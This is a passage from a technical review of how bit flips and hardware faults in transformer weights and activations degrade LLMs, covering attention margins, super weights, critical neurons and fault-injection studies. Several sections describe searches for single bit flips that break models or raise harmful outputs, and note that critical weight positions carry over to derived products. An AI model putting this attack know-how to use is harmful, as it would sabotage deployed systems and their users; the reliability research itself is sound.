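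Tests of an error detector in *TrainSDC*, which checks the residual stream for sudden changes in magnitude, give further evidence that the softmax limits the effect of score errors. When Xia and colleagues raised the number of corrupted elements from 10 to 100,000, the number of faults the detector missed fell from 25 to none in the value projection, but stayed at 32 in the attention scores and 45 in the attention weights.

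An error of limited size can still affect many tokens, because one corrupted key can attract attention from every later token. Bombari and Mondelli (2024), in *Towards Understanding the Word Sensitivity of Attention Layers*, proved a related result for a single attention layer with random weights. A suitable change to one word alters the layer's output by an amount that does not shrink as the text gets longer, because a fixed share of the tokens place nearly all their attention on the changed word. The proof assumes the text is short relative to the model's width.

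In a fully connected layer that takes in the whole text at once, the effect of one word falls with the square root of the text's length. A transformer's feed-forward component handles one token at a time, so this comparison does not rank the transformer's own components. The proof also concerns changes to the input, whereas an error in a key weight would alter every token's key.

### A theory of rounding errors in attention

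Baek (2026), in *Numerical Fragility in Transformers*, derived a bound on attention errors that includes the effect of near-ties. It covers the rounding errors that low-precision arithmetic introduces when the stored weights are correct. For one head, let $Q$, $K$ and $V$ hold the queries, keys and values of all tokens, $S$ the scores and $P$ the attention weights. The exact output is $O = PV$ and the computed one is $\tilde{O}$. Ignoring terms in the square of the rounding error,

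$$\lVert \tilde{O} - O \rVert \le \epsilon_{\text{mach}}\left[c_1 + D\,\frac{\lVert S\rVert}{\lVert P\rVert} + c_2\,D\,\frac{\lVert Q\rVert\,\lVert K\rVert}{\lVert P\rVert\sqrt{d_h}} + c_3\right]\lVert P\rVert\,\lVert V\rVert_2$$

Here $\epsilon_{\text{mach}}$ is the relative rounding error of the number format, and $c_1$, $c_2$ and $c_3$ depend on the hardware and software. The norm $\lVert V\rVert_2$ is the largest factor by which $V$ can stretch a vector, and each of the other norms is the square root of the sum of the squared entries.

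$D$ is the fastest rate at which any token's attention weights can change when its scores change. It never exceeds 1/2 and approaches this limit when two tokens tie. With two tokens it equals $2A_1A_2$, twice the rate in the table above, because the two scores can move in opposite directions. $D$ is 0.499 for the narrow margin and 0.0007 for the wide one. A wide margin therefore almost removes the two terms for score errors, unless the scores are very large. It leaves the terms $c_1$ and $c_3$, which cover rounding in the softmax and in the final multiplication by $V$.

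Baek first checked the attention part on a toy attention map of two tokens by two, in 20 settings with different margins and value sizes. Predicted and measured errors had a correlation of 0.999999. This confirms that the formula describes small errors in a case simple enough to check completely, but a language model has many attention heads and processes much longer texts.

The results on GPT-2 were much weaker. Baek added up the predicted errors from attention, LayerNorm and the other operations in each block, and accounted for how later blocks could amplify them. Over 18 runs, the prediction had an average correlation of 0.37 with the model's actual rounding error, which corresponds to about 14% of the variation. Without accounting for amplification, the correlation was 0.21.

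Baek also restored one block at a time to full precision to see which blocks mattered most. The theory ranked 64% of pairs of blocks correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. In another experiment, Baek used the theory to reduce errors by adjusting the constant inside LayerNorm, which leaves attention unchanged.

None of the GPT-2 experiments isolates the attention terms. One reason these terms may predict poorly is that $D$ is a maximum over tokens. In a text of 1,024 tokens, most heads will probably have at least one token close to a tie. $D$ would then be near 1/2 in almost every head and could not distinguish fragile heads from robust ones.

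According to the softmax argument, small errors in attention do harm only where margins are narrow. Attention was robust in the translation model that Sun, Zhang and colleagues tested, but the argument could still be right if most of that model's margins were wide. *TrainSDC* does not test this prediction, because many of its errors were too large. If the activations were in BF16, flipping four of the 16 bits would have changed the top exponent bit in a quarter of the corrupted numbers. Many queries and keys would then have become enormous, and errors of that size override even wide margins.

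A direct test would group attention heads by the gap between their highest scores on ordinary text, then add the same small error to the scores in each group. If heads with near-ties degraded no more than the others, the softmax could not be the main reason attention is fragile under small errors.

### Shared key and value heads

Because four query heads share each key head in Llama 3.1 8B, an error in one key weight changes the scores in four heads, but an error in one query weight changes them in only one. Let $u_{s,j}$ be coordinate $j$ of token $s$ after normalisation, and suppose a fault changes by $\delta$ the weight that links this coordinate to coordinate $i$ of the key or query. Leaving out the rotation for position, the score that token $t$ gives to token $s$ in head $h$ changes by

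$$\text{key weight: } \frac{\delta\,q^{(h)}_{t,i}\,u_{s,j}}{\sqrt{d_h}} \ \text{ in four heads}, \qquad \text{query weight: } \frac{\delta\,u_{t,j}\,k_{s,i}}{\sqrt{d_h}} \ \text{ in one head}$$

Value weights have the same influence. Each number in a shared value head goes to four attention heads, so its effect passes through 4 × 4,096 = 16,384 output weights, compared with 4,096 without sharing.

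If the effects in the four heads that share a key weight are similar in size and independent, random noise on that weight should do about four times as much damage as the same noise on a query weight. But the key projection has only a quarter as many weights, so equal noise on every weight should do about the same total damage in either projection. The same should be true of particle hits, because they strike the smaller key matrix a quarter as often. Sharing key and value weights across heads mainly helps an attacker who can flip only a few bits, because each flip in a shared weight affects more of the model.

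Key errors can also cancel in a way that query errors cannot. If coordinate $j$ has the same value in every token, an error in a key weight that multiplies it shifts all of a given token's attention scores by the same amount, which leaves the softmax output unchanged. In Llama models, rotary position embeddings make this cancellation inexact.

Huang, Di and Li (2026) offer some indirect evidence on shared heads in *Not All Errors Are Equal*. They injected faults into three open-weight models on 13 tasks and concluded that parts which reduce the number of dimensions amplify errors, while parts which increase it dampen them. In Llama 3.1 8B, sharing makes the key and value projections reduce 4,096 dimensions to 1,024, when they would otherwise keep all 4,096. *ReaLM* found keys and values robust in Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, which don't share heads, so that result may not carry over to newer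 models that do. Baek leaves shared heads to future work.

An error in a computed key also stays in use longer than an error in a computed query. During generation, software stores each token's keys and values and reuses them for every later token, but it uses each query only once. Xie and colleagues found that errors did more harm when they occurred while the model was processing the prompt than while it was generating its answer, and attributed this to the stored keys and values.

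### Which attention projection is most sensitive

The available measurements do not all single out the same projection.

| Measurement | Query and key | Value | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong computed values in a trained model (Xie and colleagues) | Low | Low | High |
| Wrong computed values in training, immediate effect (Xia and colleagues) | Modest | Large | Large |
| Wrong computed values in training, effect at the end (Xia and colleagues) | Largest | Mostly fades | Mostly fades |
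| Curvature per stored weight (Mingze Wang and colleagues) | Lower | Higher | Higher |

The output projection ranks high in every row except the one for lasting effects in training. Only the curvature estimates concern stored weights, and they rank queries and keys below the feed-forward component. If most of the critical attention weights that Khalil and Hoque found were in the value and output projections, the softmax would explain little of attention's fragility in their searches.

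A rough calculation also suggests that flipping one bit of an eight-bit query weight has little effect through the softmax. In a matrix whose largest weight is 0.8, flipping the top bit changes a weight by 0.81. If the input coordinate and the matching key coordinate are both about 1, the score changes by $0.81/\sqrt{128}$, or about 0.07. Even if two tokens are exactly tied, this moves less than 2% of the attention from one to the other, in one of the model's 1,024 heads. The product of the two coordinates would have to be above 110 to overturn the wide margin of 8 in the example.

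The same flip in an output weight changes one coordinate of the residual stream by 0.81 times the activation that the weight multiplies. This error is also small if the activation is of ordinary size, and five such flips could hardly ruin Llama 3.1 8B. If the five flips that Khalil and Hoque found were in eight-bit attention weights, those weights probably multiplied unusually large activations.

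## Single feed-forward weights that break a model

An error in one weight that multiplies an unusually large activation can ruin a model. The best-documented examples are in the feed-forward component, which Khalil and Hoque's search rarely selected. In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) set just one of Llama-7B's 6.7 billion weights to zero, and the model could no longer write sensible text. They named such weights super weights.

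### Removing one weight from Llama-7B

Yu and colleagues tested the damaged model on seven sets of questions and two text collections, WikiText-2 and the web pages of C4. As a control, they kept the super weight and removed the 7,000 largest other weights, some of which are larger than the super weight.

| Llama-7B | Average accuracy | Perplexity, C4 | Perplexity, WikiText-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 70.1% | 7.08 | 5.67 |
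| Without the super weight | 35.1% | 764 | 1,211 |
| Without 7,000 other large weights | 69.2% | 7.57 | 6.08 |
| Without the super weight, its activation restored | 50.1% | 476 | 721 |

They describe the 35.1% average as guessing, which is nearly right, since guessing would average about 29% across the seven tasks. Four tasks offer four options, two offer two, and LAMBADA asks for a missing word, which a guess would almost never get right. On LAMBADA, accuracy fell from 73.5% to 0.5%.

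The paper lists super weights in nine models from the Llama, Mistral, OLMo and Phi families. Each model has between one and six, all in down projections and most in the first five blocks. Exceptions include one in the 25th of OLMo-7B's 32 blocks. The search method identifies super weights by spikes in both the input and the output of a down projection. It could not have found one in any other matrix, which partly explains why all those listed are in down projections.

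### From one weight to a lasting activation

The down projection computes each coordinate of its output as a weighted sum:

$$y_j = \sum_k W_{jk}\,a_k$$

Here $a_k$ is coordinate $k$ of the product of the gate and up projections. In Llama-7B's third block, coordinate 7003 of this product is far larger than the others. The block multiplies it by the super weight and adds the result to coordinate 3968 of the residual stream, creating a massive activation of the kind RMSNorm models often have. Later blocks only add to the stream, so the value keeps the same size and position whatever the prompt.

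Removing the super weight shrank this activation by 75%, so other weights must supply the remaining quarter. In models with several super weights, the weights often write to the same coordinate of the residual stream, as all three do in Llama 30B and all four do in OLMo-7B.

Removing the super weight shifts the model's output towards common words. Given "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact Llama-7B predicts "cold" with a probability of 81.4%. Without the super weight, its top prediction is "the", at 9.0%. Over 500 LAMBADA prompts, the removal roughly doubled the probability of "the" and raised that of a comma about tenfold.

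Yu and colleagues measured how much of the damage comes from losing the massive activation by removing the super weight but restoring the activation where it first appears. Average accuracy rose from 35.1% to 50.1%, which recovers about 43% of the lost accuracy. The true recovery may be smaller, because on two of the tasks the restored model's printed scores match the intact model's to two decimal places. That is implausible for a model with a perplexity of 721 and may be a copying error. On the other five tasks, the recovery is 31%. In language-modelling loss, it is only about 10% on either text collection.

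The super weight must therefore do something besides create the massive activation. Yu and colleagues note that it affects the same coordinate in every token, whereas massive activations occur in only a few tokens. A single weight may also be too narrow an explanation for tokens with very large vectors. *Demystifying Singular Defects in Large Language Models* (Wang et al., 2025) attributes them to the input direction that the module as a whole stretches most.

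Super weights tolerate some changes. Yu and colleagues multiplied them by factors from 0 to 3 and found that a moderate increase slightly improved accuracy. A training experiment by Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, suggests that adjusting many large weights at once can do much more harm. They trained only the 100 largest weights of OLMo-1B and froze the rest. Accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, fell from 60.7% to 25.3%, which is chance level. Across their experiments, this kind of training changed the selected weights by only 8% on average. Training 4,096 randomly chosen down-projection weights instead raised accuracy to 64.2%, although they ran this control only once. Training follows the slope of the loss, so these changes are closer to a worst-case perturbation than to random noise.

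### Super weights in newer models

Subramanian and colleagues also repeated the removal test. Removing weights at locations they credit to Yu and colleagues broke all five models they tried. OLMo-1B's perplexity rose from 13 to 47,951, and those of Mistral-7B and Llama 3 8B became infinite. They had no published locations for five other models, including Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Gemma 2 9B, so they removed the two largest down-projection weights instead. This changed nothing, and they conclude that the effect does not apply to all language models.

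The test does not fully support that conclusion, because a search by size could easily miss a super weight. The control with 7,000 large weights had already shown in Llama-7B that size is a poor guide to super weights.

Two of the five models that seemed unaffected do have a few critical neurons. In *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025) looked for such neurons in 21 models with 0.5 to 72 billion weights. A neuron here is a single computed value, to which thousands of weights can contribute. They added noise to the input, ranked neurons by how much their values changed, and set the top ones to zero until perplexity had risen at least tenfold. Zeroing four neurons was enough in the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 1B and 3B, and it raised the 1B model's perplexity from 18 to 1.6 million. Across the 21 models, critical neurons clustered in the down projections of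 the first and last blocks.

The damage often came suddenly as Qin and colleagues masked more neurons. In a model with 70 billion weights, the probability of "Paris" as the capital of France fell from 74% with one critical neuron masked to 46% with two and 0.0005% with three. They take this as evidence that the neurons matter only as a group. However, they masked the neurons in a fixed order, so this example does not show what masking only the third would have done.

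Tests on image-and-text models found critical neurons in similar places. *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core* (2025) reports that breaking such a model generally takes fewer masked neurons in the down projection than in the gate projection. In one 32-block model, the four critical neurons were in the second and 31st blocks, the same blocks in which Llama 2 7B adds and then cancels its massive activations.

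*Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* (Su, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that mixture-of-experts models depend on a very small number of their experts (the alternative feed-forward components), and identifies these experts in several versions of Qwen3-30B-A3B. Wesel (2025), in *Language models are getting harder to kill*, a blog post for the company Ceramic AI, looked for single weights instead. Of four models, only a Qwen3 model broke when he zeroed the candidates, which were three weights in three different experts. Wesel suggests, but did not test, that the usual training penalties for overloading an expert prevent super weights and that Qwen3's penalty is looser.

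The same post reports that removing super weights from the Qwen3 model made other tokens attend less to the first token, where massive activations usually occur. Evidence for super weights in recent models is limited overall, and nobody appears to have published a search for them in a model released in 2026.

### One flipped bit in Qwen, Llama and Gemma models

Experiments can remove a whole weight, but a memory fault flips one of its bits. Guo and colleagues searched seven models for single bit flips that reduce MMLU accuracy to below 25%. They allowed only flips that keep the weight within the existing range of its matrix or vector, so extreme values such as $10^{36}$ cannot explain the damage.

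They ranked flips by the slope of the loss times the size of the change and tested the top 100. In every BF16 model, the best single flip reduced exact-match accuracy to zero. The number of flips that succeeded on their own varied widely:

| Model | BF16 | Eight-bit, matrices only | Eight-bit, all weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8 | 2 | 8 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 53 | 2 | 62 |
| Qwen3-4B | 15 | 2 | 3 |
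| Qwen3-8B | 38 | 2 | 4 |
| Qwen3-14B | 40 | 2 | 2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 52 | 2 | 4 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 22 | 0 | 22 |

The last column includes the gains and other small vectors that the conversion software leaves in floating point. The counts are rough. A separate comparison in the paper gives a count of 39 for a model labelled Llama 3 in one place and Llama 3.1 in another, apparently in the same setting as the 4 above.

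In Llama 3.1 8B, many of the critical bits were in the second block's down projection. When Guo and colleagues excluded that matrix and searched again, they found 18 more critical flips, mostly in the first block's down projection. So for single flips in this model, the most dangerous weights are feed-forward weights, whereas Khalil and Hoque report that its attention and normalisation are more fragile than its feed-forward weights.

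A large activation could explain why one matrix has so many critical bits. If a fault changes weight $W_{jk}$ by $\delta$, coordinate $j$ of the output changes by $\delta a_k$. If $a_k$ is 500 for some token and a bit flip changes the weight by 0.8, the residual stream receives an error of 400, compared with 0.4 if $a_k$ were 0.5. This applies to all 4,096 weights in column $k$, not just to a super weight. The slope with respect to each of these weights also has $a_k$ as a factor, so a ranking by slope tends to put them near the top.

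In Gemma 3 12B, by contrast, the critical bits were in blocks 12 to 18, and the counts suggest that most were in gains. No single flip in its eight-bit matrices succeeded, and the best attack on them took five flips. When the search also included the floating-point vectors, 22 single flips succeeded, as many as in the BF16 model. In a second test, on classifying film reviews as positive or negative, no single flip succeeded in the matrices alone, six succeeded when the vectors were included, and seven succeeded in the BF16 model. These counts are consistent with Gemma 3's use of output normalisations, which should limit the damage from wrong matrix weights but not from errors in their own gains.

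In Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B, flips chosen on MMLU also reduced accuracy to zero on film reviews and school mathematics problems. The damaged models still scored 32% and 41% on ARC-Easy. ARC-Easy scores can hide severe damage. OLMo-7B still scored 60.5% on the test after losing two super weights, although its perplexity was 42,024.

### Other single-bit studies

Yan, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Has the Two-Decade-Old Prophecy Come True?*, give a direct comparison of components, but their text and table disagree. They searched compressed Qwen and DeepSeek models for damaging bits and grouped the results by component:

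| Component | Accuracy after flips | Perplexity | Share of harmful outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward | 18.3% | 34.1 | 28.7% |
| Output matrix | 24.3% | 89.2 | 58.9% |
| Attention | 29.3% | 75.4 | 82.4% |
| Embedding | 38.1% | 58.3 | 35.2% |

According to the text, attention and the output matrix are the most sensitive, and flips in the output matrix do the most overall damage. In the table, however, accuracy is lowest after flips in the feed-forward component. The table's labels for the output matrix and the feed-forward component may have been swapped, because another figure listed there for the feed-forward component is given in the text for the output matrix. If the labels were swapped, feed-forward flips would leave accuracy at 24.3%, still below the figure for attention.

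The ranking is different when measured by perplexity or by the share of harmful outputs, such as answers that call for violence. Attention might therefore matter most for a model's safety behaviour, even if feed-forward faults reduce accuracy more. It is also unclear whether each row describes single flips, because Yan and colleagues say they tested groups in units of 500. The study is too ambiguous to settle the ranking, but it does not support the idea that feed-forward weights are safe.

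Wang and colleagues compared Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-2B with image-and-text models built on them, and showed how far a bit's importance carries over from one model to another. They took 64 bits that the method of Das and colleagues had selected in Llama-2-7B and flipped the same positions, one at a time, in three image-and-text models. Every flip reduced the model's accuracy by at least half. For Mistral-7B, 62 or 63 of the 64 flips did so. Wang and colleagues do not break their results down by component.

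The 50% loss given in the paper's summary holds only for some models and search methods, but these limits are missing from the summary. None of the 64 bits that the same method chose in Gemma-2-2B caused a loss that large in the model's image-and-text versions, though another method found five or six that did. Wang and colleagues suspect that Gemma 2 has weaker activation outliers. The image questions also have no lettered options, so they lack the 25% floor that guessing provides on MMLU.

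Critical weights seem to stay in the same positions after further training. Yu and colleagues found super weights at the same coordinates in the chat versions of Llama 2 7B and Mistral-7B as in the base models. Someone who knows where a public model's critical weights are may therefore know where they are in many products built on it.

### The average weight and the worst weight

A component can be robust on average and still contain the most dangerous weight in the model. Llama-7B has about 4.3 billion feed-forward weights. Removing its super weight raises the loss on WikiText-2 by

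$$\ln\frac{1211}{5.67} \approx 5.4$$

If removing any other feed-forward weight left the loss unchanged, the average rise per feed-forward weight would be about $1.2 \times 10^{-9}$. Attention would be about eight times as fragile on average if removing any one of its weights raised the loss by $10^{-8}$, but removing the worst feed-forward weight would still raise the loss more than 500 million times as much as removing any attention weight.

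Random tests measure something close to the average. A random sample of 10,000 feed-forward weights from Llama-7B would have about a 1 in 430,000 chance of including the super weight. The curvature estimates of Mingze Wang and colleagues are also averages, so the modest ranking of feed-forward weights does not rule out a few critical ones.

This distinction does not fully explain why the fault searches disagree, because Khalil and Hoque also looked for the worst weights. If their layers were single matrices, they flipped 58,720 high-scoring bits in the same down projection where Guo and colleagues found many critical bits.

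### Number formats and candidate lists

Eight-bit storage reduces the number of critical bits but does not eliminate them. In Llama 3.1 8B, it cut the number of successful single-bit flips from 52 to between 2 and 4. Flipping a top bit can still have the same effect as removing a super weight. If the super weight is the largest weight in its matrix, it is stored as 127 steps, and the flip changes it to $127 - 128 = -1$ step, or almost zero. The same flip would make a small weight in that column large, and that weight would multiply the same large activation.

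The most harmful bit to flip also depends on the number format. *FlipLLM* always flips the top bit, but in a four-bit format that *SilentStriker* covers, flipping the second-lowest bit of a stored zero does the most harm, turning it into 8.

The choice of candidates probably matters more. Wang and colleagues compared five search methods on Llama-2-7B, storing the attacked matrix in the same eight-bit format each time. The method of Das and colleagues chose 64 flips, and 61 of them raised perplexity above 1,000. Another method, which used no text to choose its bits, also chose 64, but none raised perplexity to 100. Someone who used only that method would have concluded that the model was robust to single flips.

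*RIFT*'s ranking favours gains and large weights, so it could miss a super weight, which need not be especially large. *SilentStriker* searches only the seven attention and feed-forward matrices, so it cannot find a critical gain.

*FlipLLM* scores each layer separately, so gains cannot displace feed-forward weights in its first stage. A tie between layers is a more likely explanation for the missing feed-forward weights. The program selects the layer with the lowest accuracy, but accuracy cannot fall below zero. If flips in an attention layer and in the second block's down projection both left Llama 3.1 8B near 0%, a difference of one or two questions out of 570 would decide which layer the search kept. The down projection could then be missing from the final results even though it was just as critical.

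A tie would not explain the statement that flips in feed-forward layers generally did little harm, though that could still be true of most of these flips. Guo and colleagues found critical bits mainly in two of the 96 feed-forward matrices in Llama 3.1 8B. Khalil and Hoque did not publish the first-stage accuracy for each matrix, which would show whether those two stood out.

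## Random hardware faults during use and training

A cosmic particle or an ageing chip can cause an error anywhere in a model, whereas a fault search looks for the place where an error does the most damage. To study these random faults, researchers flip bits at random places while a model runs and count how often its answer goes wrong. Some flips crash the program, which an operator will notice. Others cause silent data corruption, in which the program finishes normally but gives a wrong answer.

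The first such study of language models, by Agarwal, Chan and Pattabiraman (2023), concluded that the models were quite resilient and reportedly found all transformer layers similarly sensitive. The models were small, with 39 to 223 million weights, and the tests used ten inputs per dataset. Since 2025, other groups have run similar studies on models with billions of weights, and most have found differences between components.

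### Wrong weights and wrong results

In *Demystifying the Resilience of Large Language Model Inference* (2025), Sun, Coalson and colleagues injected more than 13 million faults, one per run, into Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5-7B, Falcon3-7B and several other models. Some faults changed a stored weight for the whole run, while others changed one computed value during a single calculation.

Suppose a matrix $W$ turns each token's vector $x_t$ into $y_t = Wx_t$. An error of $\delta$ then has these effects:

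$$\text{in the weight } W_{jk}: \ \Delta y_{t,j} = \delta\,x_{t,k} \ \text{ for every token } t, \qquad \text{in one result } y_{s,j}: \ \Delta y_{s,j} = \delta \ \text{ for token } s \text{ only}$$

A wrong weight damages one coordinate of every token, and the next matrix spreads the error to all the other coordinates. If the weights are correct but a single computed result is wrong, the error damages one token and can reach others only if they later attend to it.

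In the experiments, wrong weights did more harm than wrong computation results. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, wrong weights made the model produce repeated or meaningless text in 13.28% of runs, compared with about 1% for wrong computation results. When the models wrote out their reasoning, a wrong computation result during the reasoning hardly ever changed the final answer, because the model could recover in later steps. A wrong weight was still there when the model wrote its answer, and accuracy fell by about a tenth.

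The two kinds of fault differed slightly in size. Sun, Coalson and colleagues assumed that error-correcting memory would repair any single flipped bit, so they always flipped two bits in a stored weight. The common form of this memory also detects double flips and would normally report them instead of letting the model continue. The results for weights therefore apply best to memory without such protection.

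The study sampled only the attention and feed-forward matrices and published no ranking of the two. Performance fell by an average of 2.28% across all models, tasks and fault types.

### The top exponent bit

Most of the damage comes from flips in one bit position in each weight, which was the top exponent bit in the 16-bit weights that Sun, Coalson and colleagues studied. Flips in the fraction bits never produced meaningless text.

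If two of a weight's 16 bits flip at random, the top exponent bit will be hit 12.5% of the time. That is close to the share of runs that produced meaningless text (13.28%, apparently for Qwen2.5-7B) and to the drop in that model's GSM8K accuracy (13.09%). Almost every flip of the top exponent bit may therefore have ruined Qwen2.5-7B's output, whichever matrix it hit. If so, a ranking of components would be of little use for this kind of fault. Falcon3-7B's accuracy fell by only 9.36%, so at least a quarter of these flips must have been harmless in that model.

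Chai and colleagues found the same pattern at a lower level, in the instructions a graphics processor (GPU) executes. They flipped bits in the processor's 32-bit registers while six models ran, with 500 flips at each bit position tested. Flipping the top exponent bit caused silent errors in 23.4% of runs on GPT-2 and 24.2% on Llama 3.2. At most other positions, the rate was below 1%. If the other 31 bits average 0.5%, the top exponent bit alone would account for about 60% of all silent errors. Flipping the adjacent sign bit did far less harm.

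Registers also hold memory addresses, and a wrong address usually crashes the program. Most bit positions had a crash rate between 10% and 33%, and illegal memory accesses caused over 90% of the crashes. A crash, the most likely visible failure after a random GPU fault, therefore has little to do with which component the model was computing.

As in the fault searches, the number format matters because it affects how far a flip can move a weight. Sun, Coalson and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B was most vulnerable in BF16 and least vulnerable in FP16, whose smaller exponent limits that movement. With weights stored in four or eight bits, random double flips caused almost no loss. Guo and colleagues found a few critical bits in eight-bit models, but a random flip would almost never hit one of them.

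A bit flip can produce an invalid result in FP16. *FT2*, a 2025 paper by Sun, Zhu and colleagues on protecting models during use, gives an example in which flipping the top exponent bit turns 1.586 into NaN.

### Normalisation looks robust under random faults

Two studies ranked whole components, and both put normalisation last, where the fault searches had put it near the top.

Chen, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Bit-Flip Error Resilience in LLMs*, used GPT-2 to classify film reviews as positive or negative. They flipped one random bit in 0.1%, 1%, 5% or 10% of the stored weights of one component at a time. Accuracy fell most with faults in the embedding, moderately with faults in attention and feed-forward weights, and least with faults in normalisation.

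At the same fault rate, normalisation gets far fewer faults than the embedding because it has far fewer parameters. The 124-million-weight version of GPT-2 has 38,400 normalisation parameters (gains and offsets) and about 39.4 million embedding weights. A 0.1% rate therefore produces 38 flips in normalisation and about 39,400 in the embedding. Only one flip in 32 hits the top exponent bit, so about one such flip occurs in normalisation and 1,230 in the embedding. Normalisation could therefore rank low for fragility in this test even if each gain is very fragile.

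The number of errors may explain why the embedding result differs from that of the 2020 translation model, in which embeddings were relatively robust. The translation experiment changed only ten weights. At an error rate of 0.1%, a GPT-2 embedding row of 768 numbers has a 54% chance of containing at least one wrong weight, so nearly every review would include damaged tokens.

The reported effects seem too small for the stated method, however. Chen, Tan and colleagues report that GPT-2 still classified 81.31% of reviews correctly with a fault rate of 0.1% throughout the model during use. If that rate applies to the weights, about 3,900 of them would have a flipped top exponent bit. They also report that 99.9988% of GPT-2's weights lie between −2 and 2. Flipping the top exponent bit makes almost any weight in that range enormous or invalid, and a model with thousands of such weights should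 do no better than guessing, which would score about 50%. Perhaps the software limited extreme values, or the rate means something else. If so, the ranking may describe milder errors than the stated method implies.

The second ranking, by Chai and colleagues, concerns computed values. They injected 5,000 faults into each of their six models, which came from the GPT-2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families and had up to 3.2 billion weights. They then compared each component's output with its fault-free output. The measure is the share of deviating outputs that led to a wrong final answer:

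| Component in which the error appeared | Share leading to a wrong answer |
|---|---|
| Output matrix | Highest in every model, over 18% in Qwen3-0.6B |
| Attention | About 3% to 6% |
| Feed-forward | About 3% to 6% |
| Normalisation | Generally below 2% |

The output matrix probably ranks first because no later layer can dampen its errors. It produces the scores for the next token, and one huge wrong score is enough to select the wrong token.

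The normalisation result is consistent with the earlier evidence about gains. An error in a stored gain affects every token each time the model runs, whereas an error in the normalisation's output affects one token once. In these models, the residual stream also still holds the correct value, because the faulty copy goes only to the next component. Whether to protect the calculation is therefore a separate decision from whether to protect the stored gains.

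These studies do not support a simple rule about depth. Chen, Tan and colleagues found that errors in activations did more harm near the input, where more blocks follow, but Huang and colleagues report that early blocks can correct errors. Chai and colleagues found a peak of nearly 30% in the first block of Llama 3.2 3B, peaks at blocks 18 and 24 in the Qwen3 models, and no marked peak in Llama 3.2 1B. Some of these peaks may be due to chance, since the 5,000 faults in Llama 3.2 3B were spread over 28 blocks, fewer than 180 per block, and many had no effect.

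### Whether the next operation absorbs the error

Ranking whole components hides differences between the matrices inside them, and *FT2* gives a rule for distinguishing those matrices. Sun, Zhu and colleagues (2025) injected more than 11 million faults into seven models, including Llama-2-7B, OPT-6.7B and GPT-J-6B. Each run had one fault in a computed value: one flipped bit, two flipped bits or one flipped exponent bit. A single random bit flip made the answer wrong in about 1% to 3% of runs.

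They call a matrix critical if no scaling operation or activation function acts on its result before the next matrix, because such an operation can shrink an extreme value before it spreads. Huang and colleagues offer a rival explanation, that reducing the number of dimensions amplifies errors, and recommend checking matrices that reduce this number or keep it unchanged.

The two explanations predict different results for Llama-2-7B. The table compares these predictions with measurements by Xie and colleagues, who set an error rate per bit instead of injecting single faults. Here, "scaling" in the *FT2* rule is taken to mean dividing attention scores by $\sqrt{d_h}$, not normalisation.

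| Projection | What happens to its result | Critical under the *FT2* rule | Number of dimensions | Measured sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query, key | Scaling, then softmax | No | Unchanged | Lower |
| Value | Weighted average over tokens | Yes | Unchanged | Lower |
| Output | Added to the residual stream | Yes | Unchanged | High |
| Gate | Activation function (SiLU) | No | Increased | Lower |
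| Up | Multiplied by the gate's result | Yes | Increased | Lower |
| Down | Added to the residual stream | Yes | Reduced | High |

The output and down projections should be sensitive under both explanations, and they were the two most sensitive matrices in the measurements. The first belongs to attention and the second to the feed-forward component, but both write directly to the residual stream, so nothing reduces an error before it gets there. For faults in computed values, grouping matrices by whether they write directly to the residual stream is more useful than separating attention from feed-forward weights. It would also explain why Chai and colleagues found similar figures for the two components, since each contains one matrix that does so.

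Neither explanation fits the other rows completely. The explanation based on the number of dimensions wrongly predicts that queries and keys are sensitive, while the *FT2* rule overestimates the sensitivity of the value and up projections. The low result for values may come partly from number formats, which also exaggerated the contrast between keys and the output projection in this experiment. The gate may explain the result for the up projection. The SiLU function turns a gate value of −5 into about −0.033, which shrinks an error of 1,000 in the up projection to about 33. With a gate value of 2, the same error grows to about 1,760.

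The activation function does not always absorb errors in the gate either. SiLU turns large negative numbers into almost zero but leaves large positive numbers nearly unchanged. An error that changes a gate value to −1,000 therefore only removes one number from the calculation, while an error that changes it to 1,000 passes through at full size. The rule describes how often a matrix's errors survive, so a particular error can still do harm.

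A test of protection methods gives further evidence that both the attention and feed-forward components contain critical matrices. Sun, Zhu and colleagues compared several versions of clipping, which forces computed values back into their normal range, on Llama-2-7B, using GSM8K and flipped exponent bits. An older method that clips feed-forward results lowered the rate of wrong answers by 1.71 percentage points. The best older method, which clips some attention results and corrects NaNs, left a rate of 1.25%. Clipping the results of the matrices selected by the *FT2* rule, in both components, left a rate of 0.19%.

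An operation that limits the size of an error can still pass on a wrong decision. Mixture-of-experts models have a small router that scores the experts and sends each token (a word or word fragment) to a few of them. The router can only choose among the existing experts, even if a score is very wrong. When Sun, Coalson and colleagues flipped two bits in router weights, the choice of experts changed in 78.6% of runs. In 47.4% of those runs, at least one token of the translation also changed. Translation scores fell by only about 2% on average.

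### Does normalisation contain errors or spread them?

Sun, Coalson and colleagues say that normalisation keeps errors contained, while Xie and colleagues say that it spreads them across the vector. Both can be true of the same event. Sun, Coalson and colleagues include a picture in which a huge value in one token's vector disappears at the next normalisation. The picture uses colour for the size of each number, so this change is easy to see. It would be much harder to see that the correct coordinates had shrunk towards zero, which is the damage that Xie and colleagues describe.

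Normalisation therefore keeps an extreme value from growing further, but the token may lose its content. The effect depends on whether later tokens need that content. One spoiled token in a long prompt may make no difference, but a wrong weight can spoil every token in the same way.

Chai and colleagues suggest that LayerNorm suppresses such errors better than RMSNorm because it subtracts the mean, and that this explains why GPT-2 withstood faults slightly better than the much larger Qwen3-1.7B. The arithmetic gives little support for this, because both methods lose the correct information when one value is enormous. In a vector of 768 coordinates, LayerNorm turns that value into about 27.7 and the others into about −0.04, while RMSNorm turns them into about 27.7 and almost zero. Chai and colleagues also describe GPT-2 as normalising both before and after each component, but it normalises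 only before each one and once more at the end. Some other difference between the models must explain most of the result.

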